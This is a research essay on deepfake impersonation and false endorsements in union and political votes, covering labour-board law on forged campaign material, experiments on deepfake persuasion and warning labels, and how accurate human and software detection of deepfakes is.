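Crabtree-Ireland told a Senate subcommittee that an unknown party made a video in which his likeness made false statements about the contract and urged members to vote no (*Written Testimony of Duncan Crabtree-Ireland*, 2024). The caption identified the video as a deepfake in fine print, but many members missed this, and many asked him why he opposed the contract.

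Members could discount criticism from the deal's known opponents. But a negotiator has good reason to defend his own work, so if he turned against it, members would assume he knew of a serious problem.

Iyer (2024), in *Transcript*, records him telling the senators that "tens of thousands of people were misled". He did not say how he arrived at that number. Members ratified the contract in December 2023 with about 78% in favour, on a turnout of about 27%. They cast roughly 43,000 ballots, fewer than 10,000 of them against. If tens of thousands of members did believe the video, most of them must have learned the truth, voted yes anyway or not voted. A no vote also doesn't show that the video fooled the voter, because the contract had real critics. Bleeding Cool's *SAG-AFTRA Called Out for Using AI Image to Promote Tech Summit* names Justine Bateman and Matthew Modine among the members who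 publicly declined to support it.

Crabtree-Ireland complained that he had no federal right to demand the video's removal, and he asked the senators to pass the NO FAKES bill, which his union supports. Senator Chris Coons asked whether a right over digital replicas should also cover people who don't earn money from their likeness. Crabtree-Ireland said it should, and pointed out that his case was not commercial and could have happened to anyone.

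### Few other documented cases

Reports of other AI fakes of real people in union votes are scarce. The nearest cases differ in important ways:

- Before a 2021 union vote at an Amazon warehouse in Alabama, Twitter accounts with deepfake profile photos posed as employees and defended the company in over-the-top terms. MIT Technology Review's *Deepfake "Amazon workers" are sowing confusion on Twitter* judged that Amazon was almost certainly not responsible. The "workers" seem to have been invented personas.
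- An opposition group in the Teamsters union accused the union's leaders of promoting a contract at the delivery company UPS with photos from the internet and phony testimonials. Teamsters for Democratic Union's *Fake News Alert. Hoffa Uses Phony Member Photos & Accounts* gives only one side's account, and the accusation doesn't involve AI.
- In October 2026 Gregory Floyd, who leads a Teamsters branch in New York, objected to an advertisement in Maine's US Senate race. Raw Story's *'Shocked' union leader issues legal threat after GOP twists his words* (2026) reports that it put words in his mouth about the Democratic candidate, Troy Jackson. This was a public election, and it is unclear whether the advertisement used AI.

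There may be cases that nobody outside the workplace heard about. A fake that circulates in a group chat of a hundred nursing home workers is much less likely to reach a journalist than a fake of Hollywood's chief negotiator.

Campaigners already have ways to deliver such a fake. In 2024 the car maker Stellantis made robocalls telling tens of thousands of United Auto Workers members to vote against authorising a strike, according to the UAW's *Stellantis Is Scared*. The union did not accuse the company of impersonating anyone. But someone with a similar list of phone numbers and a short recording of the union's president could clone the president's voice for robocalls before a strike vote, as Steve Kramer did with Joe Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary.

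### The labour board's rule on forgery

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, runs the elections in which American workers decide whether to unionize. It does not run ratification votes, so its election rules would not have helped Crabtree-Ireland. But its decisions directly address campaigns that claim the support of workers who never gave it.

The main rule comes from *Midland National Life Insurance*, a 1982 decision in which the board stopped judging whether campaign statements were true. Before then, it had at times overturned elections because of a serious falsehood that the other side had no time to answer. After *Midland*, it would intervene only over "forged documents which render the voters unable to recognize propaganda for what it is". University of Houston Law Center's *Protecting The Right Of Self-Organization* quotes the board's reasoning that employees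 are "capable of recognizing campaign propaganda for what it is and discounting it".

A federal appeals court added an exception in the *Van Dorn* case of 1984. Even without a forgery, a court may overturn an election if the misrepresentation is so pervasive, and the deception so artful, that employees can't separate truth from untruth. Chief Judge Lively wrote in that case that the board had settled on the *Midland* rule "after much vacillation". The board has changed its mind several times, and it could do so again over AI without waiting for Congress.

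### Flyers that claim a worker's vote

In 2013, school bus drivers and monitors in Florida voted 112 to 74 to join the Teamsters. *Durham School Services, LP v. National Labor Relations Board* (Edwards, 2016) describes the union's campaign flyer, which printed workers' names and photographs beside the words "We are voting 'Teamster's YES!' for a better future at Durham!" One worker, April Perez, had let a union representative photograph her and had signed a document without reading it. She swore that nobody had told her the picture was for campaign material and that she had not authorised any quotation. When the union produced papers that seemed to show her support, she replied that someone might have forged her signature.

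The board held, without deciding who was right, that even if Perez opposed the union, the flyer at most misrepresented her opinion, and voters could easily see that it was campaign propaganda. The appeals court upheld the result. Judge Edwards noted that the board had applied *Midland* in the same way in *BFI Waste* (2004) and *Somerset Valley* (2011), which also concerned flyers suggesting that particular employees backed the union. The workers in *Somerset Valley*, at a New Jersey nursing home, had voted 38 to 28 for the union, according to the NLRB's *Somerset Valley Rehab and Nursing Center*.

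Forged signatures are not enough to overturn a vote either. In a case involving the rental company U-Haul, the board found that forged names on a union petition would not have stopped workers from seeing that the union was circulating it to win support. A Justice Department brief describes a flyer that falsely suggested the labour board favoured the union. The board let that vote stand too, because the flyer clearly came from the union. Under *Midland*, the board therefore considers whether voters can tell which campaign is addressing them, not whether the people named agreed to it.

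One board member, Philip Miscimarra, dissented in Perez's case and would have prohibited campaigns from publicising how named employees intend to vote without their express consent. The majority answered that Perez's actual vote remained secret, whatever the flyer said. That addresses ballot secrecy but not the false attribution. Perez's colleagues would count her as a supporter, and to correct them she would have to reveal something about her real views, which a secret ballot is supposed to let her keep private.

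The D.C. Circuit did not rule on Miscimarra's proposal because the employer had raised it too late. It avoided the question again in *Parkview Community Hospital Medical Center v. National Labor Relations Board* (2016). In that case, the union had printed two employees' names and photographs without their permission before winning the election by 251 votes to 190. The court found no forgery and nothing pervasive enough to meet the *Van Dorn* test.

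Some elections are close enough for one or two false endorsements to matter. Mondaq (2012) reports that the Teamsters won a vote at the car rental company Enterprise by 44 to 41, with two ballots in dispute. The union's flyer had included a photograph of a worker named Henriquez without his authorisation. According to The Employer Handbook, there was no credited evidence that he opposed the union, and the board ruled 2–1 that the flyer misrepresented nothing. If the flyer had changed two people's votes, it would have decided the election.

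Under these decisions, a union flyer with quotations that a chatbot wrote for real workers would probably survive an objection, as long as the flyer was plainly the union's. A large number of quotations could change that. The Parkview flyer named two people in an election with 441 votes, but a campaign with a staff list could now invent a different, personal-sounding reason for every worker on it. If half the workforce appeared in such a flyer, the employer would have a much better *Van Dorn* argument.

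Unions can avoid the problem by asking first. Another Justice Department brief quotes a petition at Keeler Die Cast, whose signers let the union use their signatures "in a leaflet or in any other way that shows my commitment". This permission is much clearer than the document Perez signed without reading. But a union might think "any other way" covered an AI video of the signer, so a form written today should specify whether it does.

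### Employers face a stricter rule

An employer who did what the Teamsters did to Perez could break the law without forging anything. In March 2012 a nursing home in Morristown, New Jersey, held a compulsory meeting two days before a union vote. *Care One at Madison Avenue, LLC v. National Labor Relations Board* (Pillard, 2016) describes how the administrator urged employees to vote no and played a slideshow of them smiling and making heart signs, set to "We Are Family". Management had taken the photographs for other purposes, including a Valentine's Day activity. The union lost 58 to 57.

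The slideshow contained no explicit message about the union, but the board found that in context it presented the employees as opponents of unionisation. The appeals court agreed that this was unlawful. Employers don't always need permission to show workers in a campaign video, but they do need it to use a worker's image in a way that attributes an opinion about the union to that worker. A video in which an unauthorised AI clone of a worker says "I'm voting no" would be a much clearer violation than photographs of smiling employees.

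*Care One at Madison Avenue, LLC* (Pearce, Johnson and Schiffer, 2014) ordered the company to stop showing employees' images in campaign videos without their consent and without a disclaimer that the video was not meant to reflect their views. That disclaimer is more useful than an "AI generated" label, because it tells viewers that the people shown may not support the message.

It is reasonable to be stricter with employers than with unions, because an employer controls people's jobs and workers may be afraid to contradict it. The law restricts that kind of pressure much more than it restricts false statements. In September 2025 a labour board judge ordered a new vote at a Kentucky food factory after the company committed several violations. Bloomberg Law's *Food Company's Violations Trigger Rerun Vote, NLRB Judge Says* (2025) reports that one of them, playing an authentic anti-union video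 of the plant manager in the breakroom up to and during the vote, was enough by itself to justify a new one. But workers' fear of their employer does not justify letting a union invent a worker's support, and Miscimarra's consent rule would be a modest burden on an honest campaign.

### A clone of an organiser's voice

Suppose that the night before a vote, workers receive a recording in which their union organiser seems to admit the union has misled them and tells them to vote no. *Midland* refers to forged documents, so the union would first have to persuade the board that a recording can count as a document. The union has a strong argument, because the board's stated concern is deceptive presentation, and a familiar voice can deceive people at least as well as a letterhead.

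The flyer cases would not help whoever made the recording. Perez's colleagues knew that the flyer came from the union and could allow for its bias. Workers who hear the organiser turn against the union will also allow for the speaker's bias, but doing so will mislead them, because an admission is more believable from someone with a reason to deny it.

However, hiding the source is not always enough to overturn a vote. In a 1991 case about a mailing forged in an employer's name, the decisive question for a federal appeals court was whether employees could reasonably have believed that the employer sent it. Under that test, a realistic clone is a stronger reason for a new election than a clumsy one. A visible label would weaken the objection, but a caption like the one on the Crabtree-Ireland video should count for little if most listeners never saw it.

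Finding the maker may be a bigger obstacle. According to the NLRB's *Election-related content*, the board sets aside elections because of objectionable conduct by a party or, "in rare cases", a third party. If nobody can trace the recording, the union has to show that this is one of the rare cases. The restriction makes sense because, if anonymous fakes easily led to new elections, a side that expected to lose could circulate a fake of its own organiser to get a second chance. But it also benefits an employer or consultant who keeps their distance from the person making the clone.

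*Midland* works badly for a union video in which a clone of a real worker praises the union. Voters know that the union published the video, so under the reasoning in the flyer and petition cases, the election result would probably stand. But that doesn't tell them that their colleague never said those words. They may discount a printed quotation because a campaigner could have written it, but they have less reason to discount what looks like a colleague speaking. The board should treat such a clone as a forgery even when the union's logo is on the screen. In a small workplace, people can ask the colleague if the video comes out early enough before the vote.

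Even a successful objection can take years to produce a new vote. The Morristown workers voted in March 2012, and the board ordered another election that September. That election still had not been held when the appeals court ruled in August 2016.

### Votes that unions run themselves

A separate law, the Labor-Management Reporting and Disclosure Act of 1959, governs elections of union officers, and the Labor Department enforces it. A member who objects to an election must first use the union's complaints process. The department can then sue, and a court can order a new election if a violation may have affected the outcome.

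The act prohibits spending union or employer money to promote a candidate, so it would probably cover a deepfake that an employer paid for to help one side. It gives less protection against a candidate who makes one with private money. Unions have to distribute candidates' campaign literature on request, at the candidate's expense, and Labor Department rules forbid them to censor it. These requirements stop incumbents from silencing challengers, but they could also force a union to send out a leaflet containing invented endorsements.

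Ratification and strike votes depend mostly on each union's own rules. Federal law gives members equal rights to take part in their union's votes, but it has no equivalent of *Midland* for fakes like the Crabtree-Ireland deepfake. A union could ban fabricated statements and have an internal body enforce the ban. The health care union 1199SEIU, for example, has an election board that runs its internal elections and sets many of their rules. Members would need to trust that the enforcing body was independent, because union leaders usually campaign for the contracts they negotiate. The Crabtree-Ireland deepfake harmed the leadership's side, but in the UPS dispute union leaders were accused of inventing support.

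## Does it change what people believe?

Fooling people does not always change what they do. Many members of SAG-AFTRA seem to have believed the fake video of their negotiator, but the contract it attacked still passed easily. A false attribution can convince people that the person said the words, change their opinion of that person, win their support for the cause, or make them doubt genuine recordings. Researchers have mostly tested attacks that make a politician seem to say something disgraceful, so they know much more about damage to reputations than about whether false endorsements win people over.

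### Believing that the person said it

People believe fake videos about as often as fake text, according to Barari, Lucas and Munger's *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*. In autumn 2020, they showed a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans a news feed like Facebook's. Some feeds included an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that the scandal deceived 42% of those who watched it as a deepfake video, 44% who heard it as audio and 42% who read it as text.

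This is only partly reassuring, because it means a forger without AI could have fooled two people in five with text alone. Deepfake video has also become much more realistic since 2020. An Irish experiment with 443 people, *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, used deepfakes that a first-year student had made quickly with online tools. The deepfakes planted false memories and, according to *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025), made viewers less willing to vote for the politicians shown. But they did not consistently work better than the same claims in text.

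What a person appears to say may matter more than the medium. Barari and colleagues also asked their participants to pick out the deepfakes among eight news clips. While 89% recognised a fake of Donald Trump announcing his resignation, only 21% recognised one of Hillary Clinton making a mild point about an opponent's tax plan. Most false endorsements are more like the Clinton clip. Few people would be surprised to hear a doctor recommend a probiotic or a retired nurse support a bus line, so most have little reason to check whether the endorsement is real.

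### Damage to the person

A fake can hurt someone's reputation even among viewers who don't believe it. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a week-long experiment that Michael Hameleers and colleagues ran in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some participants watched a real political speech. Others watched a fake in which the Democrat Nancy Pelosi sympathised with the rioters who broke into the US Capitol, or one in which Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch politician, attacked immigrants.

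Participants found the fakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, but still thought less of both politicians afterwards. Supporters' opinions fell the most, partly because opponents already rated the politicians low and had little room to lower their ratings. A fact-check made people even less likely to believe the video but did not repair the politician's reputation.

The damage had mostly faded by the end of the week, so a fake released the night before a vote is more dangerous than one released a month earlier. Repetition could change that. American participants who saw the Pelosi video twice thought even less of her, and a campaign that buys television time will show its advertisement many times.

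It is less clear that AI makes an attack more harmful. The Warren deepfake lowered people's opinion of her, but WashU reports that it did not do so significantly more than an ordinary attack ad.

### Support for the cause

The Pelosi video did not make Americans more sympathetic to the riot. This is weak evidence about false endorsements, though, because Pelosi was a highly unlikely spokesperson for the rioters and most viewers doubted the video. Someone faking an endorsement would normally choose a person the audience trusts and a statement that person might plausibly make.

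Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*. They asked 632 Americans how they would vote on an invented housing measure, before and after showing each of them a real or AI-generated video for or against it. Only 16.4% of those who saw an AI video identified it as one. Opinions changed by about the same amount after real and AI videos, and the researchers concluded that deepfakes influenced voters "just as effectively as real media".

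That conclusion goes too far because the researchers ignored the direction of change, so a voter who moved one step towards the speaker's position counted the same as one who moved one step away. They also had no comparison group that watched no video, and some people change their answers when asked the same question twice. The results suggest that real and AI videos had similar effects, but don't show that either kind persuaded anyone.

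The study also didn't test how much a trusted name adds to an argument's effect. Researchers could give one group an argument from an unknown speaker, another the same argument from a clone of someone they admire, and a third no argument. The difference in belief between the first two groups would measure the effect of the name. Such experiments would be useful because false or flattering support is common. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the many faces of political deepfakes* reports that many of the political deepfakes in a Purdue University database aim to boost a candidate rather than damage one.

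### Warnings and labels

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments using deepfake videos in which a person appears to confess. In the first two, with 175 and 275 Americans, a fictional local official admitted taking a bribe. In the third, with 223 British participants, a fictional vegan influencer admitted eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video was a deepfake, and others in the second experiment read only a general warning that deepfakes exist.

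In the first experiment, participants rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). The average was 0.87 among people who saw the deepfake after a specific warning, and −0.40 among people who saw a control video in which slot machine noise covered the confession. The difference was large (0.96 standard deviations). The table shows the share of participants in the later experiments who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

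| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake | 86% | 63% | 47% |
| Bribe, real footage | 90% | 82% | 66% |
| Eating meat, deepfake | 88% | Not tested | 56% |
| Eating meat, real footage | 83% | Not tested | 79% |

In the bribery control group, the figure was 10%. Specific warnings therefore reduced the deepfake's influence a good deal, but much of it remained. Across the three experiments, 45% to 54% of the people who had seen a warning and agreed that the video was fake still relied on it to judge the person guilty.

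This seems irrational, but the experiment may have encouraged it. Carter didn't exist, and the video was almost all that participants knew about him. Some may have answered as they would about a character in a film, who can be guilty even though the film is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out this kind of explanation. Some of their groups were also small. In the second experiment, only 34 people saw the bribery deepfake after a specific warning.

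Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, used a larger sample and gave participants more information. In their first experiment, 1,250 British adults read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a video of a synthetic witness accusing a local politician. A warning substantially reduced belief in the politician's guilt, accounting for about 13% of the variation in viewers' scores. But viewers who had read the warning still thought him guiltier than people who saw no video. Some of that suspicion is reasonable, because viewers were told only that the content was "likely to be false", and the people who saw no video had not heard anyone accuse him.

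Labels on written arguments seem to do even less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read messages about public policies with an AI label, a human label or no label. The difference in persuasion between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* reports that 92% of participants said they believed the label they saw, so widespread disbelief does not explain the result.

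People have good reason to ignore an "AI-generated" label on a policy argument, because a good argument is equally good whoever wrote it. But an endorsement gets much of its force from the person's name, so a notice that the person has not endorsed the measure would probably work better than the label. None of these experiments compared the two.

### Dismissing genuine recordings

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron came up with the idea of the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured it in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read a response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. One version stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and another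 blamed political opponents.

In the two experiments that compared text with video, these false claims raised support for the politician among participants who had read about the scandal, by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations compared with when the politician said nothing. In the first of these experiments, the share of those participants who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%.

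The claims mostly failed when participants had watched the scandal on video. In February 2021, neither version had a significant effect. In November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, but stressing uncertainty still had no significant effect. The claims may work better against video today. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments, and convincing AI video has become far more common since.

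Deepfakes may not explain much of the liar's dividend. Schiff and colleagues found that falsely calling a story misinformation worked better than apologising and at least as well as a plain denial, which politicians used long before AI. The false claims generally didn't reduce people's trust in the media.

Clark and Lewandowsky also told some participants that the real footage was a deepfake. This reduced the share who relied on the bribery confession from 90% to 66%. For the vegan influencer, the share fell only from 83% to 79%, and the average guilt rating did not drop significantly. Falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake can therefore discredit it, but not reliably.

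Party loyalty affects who will accept a politician's claim that real footage is fake. Barari and colleagues showed participants real footage of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with Russia's president. Half of the Republicans thought it was authentic, but only 20% of the Democrats did. A politician who calls such a clip fake therefore has an audience already inclined to agree.

Some politicians have claimed that damaging material about them was made with AI. *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024) describes how Trump dismissed a genuine montage of his gaffes as AI-generated, and how Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI for offensive comments that CNN had traced to him. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell political scientist, told Walker that constant vigilance is tiring and can lead people to assume content is fake until someone proves otherwise.

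### Did fakes decide any elections?

Most researchers who studied the 2024 US presidential election doubt that AI fakes decided it. Paul Barrett of New York University told Tuquero that people had not needed generative AI to mislead voters. For example, the false story that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets spread because Trump and his running mate repeated it, and the AI pictures came afterwards. In a report on that year's elections around the world, Meta said that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated. This figure leaves out anything the fact-checkers missed and doesn't measure how much influence each fake had.

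*Don't panic yet* explains why the effect should be small. A fake has to reach voters, hold their attention and change minds that party loyalty and personal experience have already shaped. Even honest campaigning rarely does this. The paper cites an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. It also cites an eight-month experiment that showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each, with minimal effect.

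These findings are a strong reason to doubt that one clip will swing a national election. The paper also argues that people care more about who is speaking than about how polished the content is, and that AI can hardly make a source seem more trustworthy. This argument fits false endorsements badly, because they copy a trusted person to make the source seem more trustworthy. They can still fail if viewers distrust the account that posted them, and in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) the accounts that posted the most deepfakes usually had few followers.

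An average effect near zero can also hide a decisive effect in a small contest. Suppose a fake reaches 1,000 of the 5,000 voters in a town election and makes 20 of them switch sides. The margin changes by 40 votes, but only 0.4% of the town's voters have switched, too few to show up in a national average. Local voters may also have no party label or newspaper coverage to help them judge a claim. *Don't panic yet* accepts that AI content could matter more where little other information is available. Daniel Schiff, one of the liar's dividend researchers, similarly limited his claim when he told Tuquero that AI misinformation was unlikely to have decided "at least the presidential election".

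There is little direct evidence that this has happened in a local race. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) mentions a candidate for mayor in Louisiana who cited a deepfake advertisement as one reason for losing. Losing candidates have a motive to say so, and winners have a motive to say that the fake made no difference.

The 2026 midterms were a bigger test, because spending on AI-generated advertisements was more than 3,000 times as high as in 2024, according to Deck. Javaid concluded that the advertisements didn't sway voters. The results fit that view, since Republicans made most of the advertisements and did badly, and James Talarico won despite being a frequent target. But nobody knows how those candidates would have done without the advertisements. A fake that turned 10,000 voters away from Talarico would have been effective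 even though he won. In *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, Bode and Groome (2026) describe a meeting of researchers just before the vote and write that fundamental questions about AI's effectiveness remain.

### Why the effect on votes is hard to measure

Detecting small effects requires very large experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change in an evenly split vote, researchers would need about 78,000 people, half of whom saw the fake. For a half-point change, they would need more than 300,000. Most deepfake experiments have had a few hundred to a few thousand participants, so they can detect larger changes in opinion but would usually miss a small shift that could decide a close race.

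An experiment of that size would also be unethical, because researchers would have to send voters false endorsements before an election. Even Schiff and colleagues had to attribute invented responses to real politicians. They limited the harm by choosing politicians who were no longer in office or running for it, and by telling participants the truth at the end.

Without an experiment, researchers have to compare voters who happened to see a fake with voters who didn't. But campaigns choose their audiences and spend most where they expect a close result, so the two groups differ from the start. Researchers often can't tell who saw a fake in a private group chat, and because ballots are secret, they have to trust what people say about their votes. News coverage also complicates the comparison, because many more people heard about the Biden robocall from journalists than received it, and they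 learned at the same time that it was fake.

Laboratory results don't translate easily into votes either. Participants have to watch a video that they might have scrolled past at home, which exaggerates its effect. But they usually see it only once and without friends recommending it, which may understate the effect of a long campaign.

### Harm when nobody is persuaded

Impersonation can harm the person copied even if the cause gains nothing. Pelosi and Buma lost standing with people who doubted the videos. Victims also have to spend time and attention on denials, which may not help much. Schiff and colleagues point out that if voters mostly ignore politicians who falsely call a real video a deepfake, they may also ignore those who say it truthfully. The audience often has no way to tell an honest denial from a false one, since both use the same words.

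Ruth Keller, the imaginary nurse whose clone supported a new bus line, would have this problem on a smaller scale. Even if every council member realised that the video was fake and it changed no votes, her neighbours might still ask why she got involved. If she said nothing, some would assume that she approved. If she later recorded a real message about the hospital where she used to work, the council might wonder whether it was fake too.

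## Can people or software detect it?

A council member who doubts a recording of Ruth Keller can listen to it closely, run it through detection software or call her. Calling is the most reliable option, but nobody can do it for every clip they receive.

### Listening and watching

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned 220 people's voices with ElevenLabs, the software behind the Biden robocall. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without telling them that some voices were AI-generated. When one clip was real and the other was that speaker's clone, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. By comparison, the figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two different people with similar voices.

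Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was AI-generated. They identified 60.8% of the clones as AI and 67.4% of the real voices as real, when guessing would give 50%. The clips averaged about five seconds, and the listeners didn't know the speakers. Listeners did better with longer clips and unscripted speech, so a 40-second robocall in a president's voice may be somewhat easier to detect.

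Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online listening game. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as in a 2021 version of the game, but only 61.3% of those from commercial services. Their accuracy on genuine recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, which Müller and Choong take as a sign that people increasingly distrust real speech. That may be right, but some of the genuine recordings came from collections that didn't exist in 2021 and may have been harder to judge. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found the opposite bias, with listeners tending to call clones human.

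Practice doesn't seem to help much. Players in the listening game improved from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after fifteen, and some of that gain may come from weaker players giving up. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but did not improve their answers.

The most relevant test for video is by Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, because every clip shows one person addressing a camera, an audience or an interviewer. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched silent five-second clips and recognised 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real ones. They did better than chance, because they called only 24% of the real clips fake, whereas someone guessing blindly would call real and fake clips "fake" equally often. The paper understates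 this result by describing the 52.6% as near chance.

Viewers couldn't tell one generator's clips from real footage, though. It animated the first frame of a real video, and viewers called its clips fake 25.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as they called real footage fake.

Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, found the opposite pattern. Their 87 viewers recognised 79% of the clips that animated a still image, but only 43% of those made from written descriptions. Those clips showed general scenes, not speakers, and came from different software. The generator probably matters more than the technique, so advice about what to look for is likely to go out of date quickly.

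### How detectors work

Most detectors are classifiers. Developers give a neural network many clips labelled real or fake and adjust it until it scores the fakes higher. Someone then chooses the score above which a new clip counts as fake. The network picks up traces that generators leave by accident, such as odd patterns in a frame's fine detail or in how pixels change between frames. People can't see many of these traces. The generator whose clips viewers could not tell from real footage was one of the easier ones for several detectors to detect.

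Detection is harder because different generators leave different traces. Researchers usually score a detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip. Guessing would score 50%. In the test by Shykula and colleagues, one detector had an AUC of 93% on one generator's videos and 57% on another's.

Classifiers can also learn shortcuts. If only the real clips in a training set had captions, a network could score well by detecting captions. Shykula and colleagues rejected real footage with on-screen text partly for this reason. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the field's apparent progress to such shortcuts.

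A second method compares speech with facial movement. For example, a speaker's lips have to close to make a "b" or an "m", so an open mouth at that moment is suspicious. But the lip-syncing system Wav2Lip was trained using a network that performs this kind of check, so a forger's software may already be trained to pass it. Honest dubbing also produces mismatched lips, and the method doesn't work on phone calls.

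A third method models one person. After a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, surrendering to Russia, *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (Boháček and Farid, 2022) used more than eight hours of authentic video to model his facial expressions and gestures. The model could distinguish him from deepfake impostors. Newer systems need less material from each person. *MOTIF* (2026) learns from many people how faces and their movements differ, then needs only some genuine clips of the person it protects. *Profiling the Voice* (2026) models how a speaker pronounces individual sounds.

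These models describe the person, not the forger's software, so a new generator doesn't automatically defeat them. A generator that copies mannerisms might, and HeyGen says its Avatar V already copies people's habitual expressions and gestures. Someone like Keller may have no public footage to build a model from. Even a perfect model would flag the clones that Indian politicians approved, because it tests whether the person performed the words, not whether they agreed to them.

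### Results on real fakes

Detectors that do well in the laboratory have often failed on the fakes people circulate. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users of social media or a deepfake-checking website had flagged in 2024. Open-source detectors' AUC, a measure of how well they separate real from fake, fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images compared with their scores on the datasets their developers had used to test them, leaving most of them close to guessing.

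The best commercial tools correctly classified 78% of the videos, 89% of the audio clips and 82% of the images. The audio figure overstates their accuracy because commercial detectors were used to help label some of the clips. Adding background music, which costs a forger nothing, made even retrained audio detectors miss many more fakes.

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on political images and videos from social media. The best commercial tool judged 93.5% of the images correctly, but the three video tools judged only 45% to 77% of the videos correctly. About 82% of the videos were fake, so labeling every video fake would have been more accurate than using any of the three tools. OpenAI's GPT-5 separated real videos from fake ones better than those tools did, though the Brennan Center has found that chatbots misjudge AI images.

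Newer video is even harder to detect. Shykula and colleagues tested nine academic detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. Their AUC ranged from 76% to 94% on another set of face fakes, but only from 44% to 70% on the new public-speaking videos. Retraining the best detector on clips from one recent generator raised its AUC to at least 93% on three of the four commercial generators, though it hadn't trained on any of the four. Old training data therefore explains much of the failure. But retraining the detector on a different generator's clips made it slightly worse overall, and developers can't easily know in advance which clips will help.

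Voice detectors have the same problem. *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 of them on real and fake speech of 180 public figures, gathered from seven social media platforms in 14 languages. Nine of the 11 had an *equal error rate* below 8% on a standard laboratory test, meaning they missed fewer than 8% of fakes when set to wrongly flag the same share of real clips. On the social media clips, all 11 had rates between 40% and 50%, where 50% is no better than guessing. The best rate after retraining was 28%. Li and colleagues blame the higher error rates on differences in language, generation methods and the compression that platforms apply to uploads.

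Commercial voice detectors seem to do better. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper from a company that sells one, cites two leaderboards on which commercial systems far outperform open ones trained on data from that laboratory test. The company's *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) reports that its detector made three errors in 4,524 files on one of these leaderboards, which uses modern voice clones. The detector may be less accurate on clips from social media, since several of the academic detectors were also nearly perfect until researchers tried them on such clips.

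### When fakes are rare

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if few of the clips it checks are fake. Suppose a platform checks 100,000 clips, of which 500 (0.5%) are fake. Its detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real clips. The detector flags 475 fakes and 4,975 of the 99,500 real clips, so under 9% of its flags are correct.

The share of flags that are correct is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of clips that are fake, *c* is the share of fakes the detector catches, and *f* is the share of real clips it wrongly flags. The table applies this formula to 100,000 clips, with *c* fixed at 95%.

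| Clips that are fake | Real clips wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 475 | 4,975 | 8.7% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 475 | About 100 | 83% |
| One in a million | 0.1% | About 0.1 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 5% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |

The third row is plausible. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) suggested that fewer than one video in a million might be a deepfake. The share must be much higher now, but nobody has a good figure.

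The same arithmetic applies to people. If viewers judged the platform's 100,000 clips as they did in the public-speaking test, they would correctly flag 263 fakes and wrongly flag 23,880 real clips, so only about 1% of the clips they flagged would be fake. They would probably be less suspicious outside an experiment in which half the clips were fake. Still, if people habitually distrusted odd-looking videos, they would mostly discredit real people.

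Detectors are much more useful when there is already reason to suspect a fake, as in the last row. If half of the videos that people report as fakes of themselves really are fake, the same mediocre detector is right 95% of the time when it flags one.

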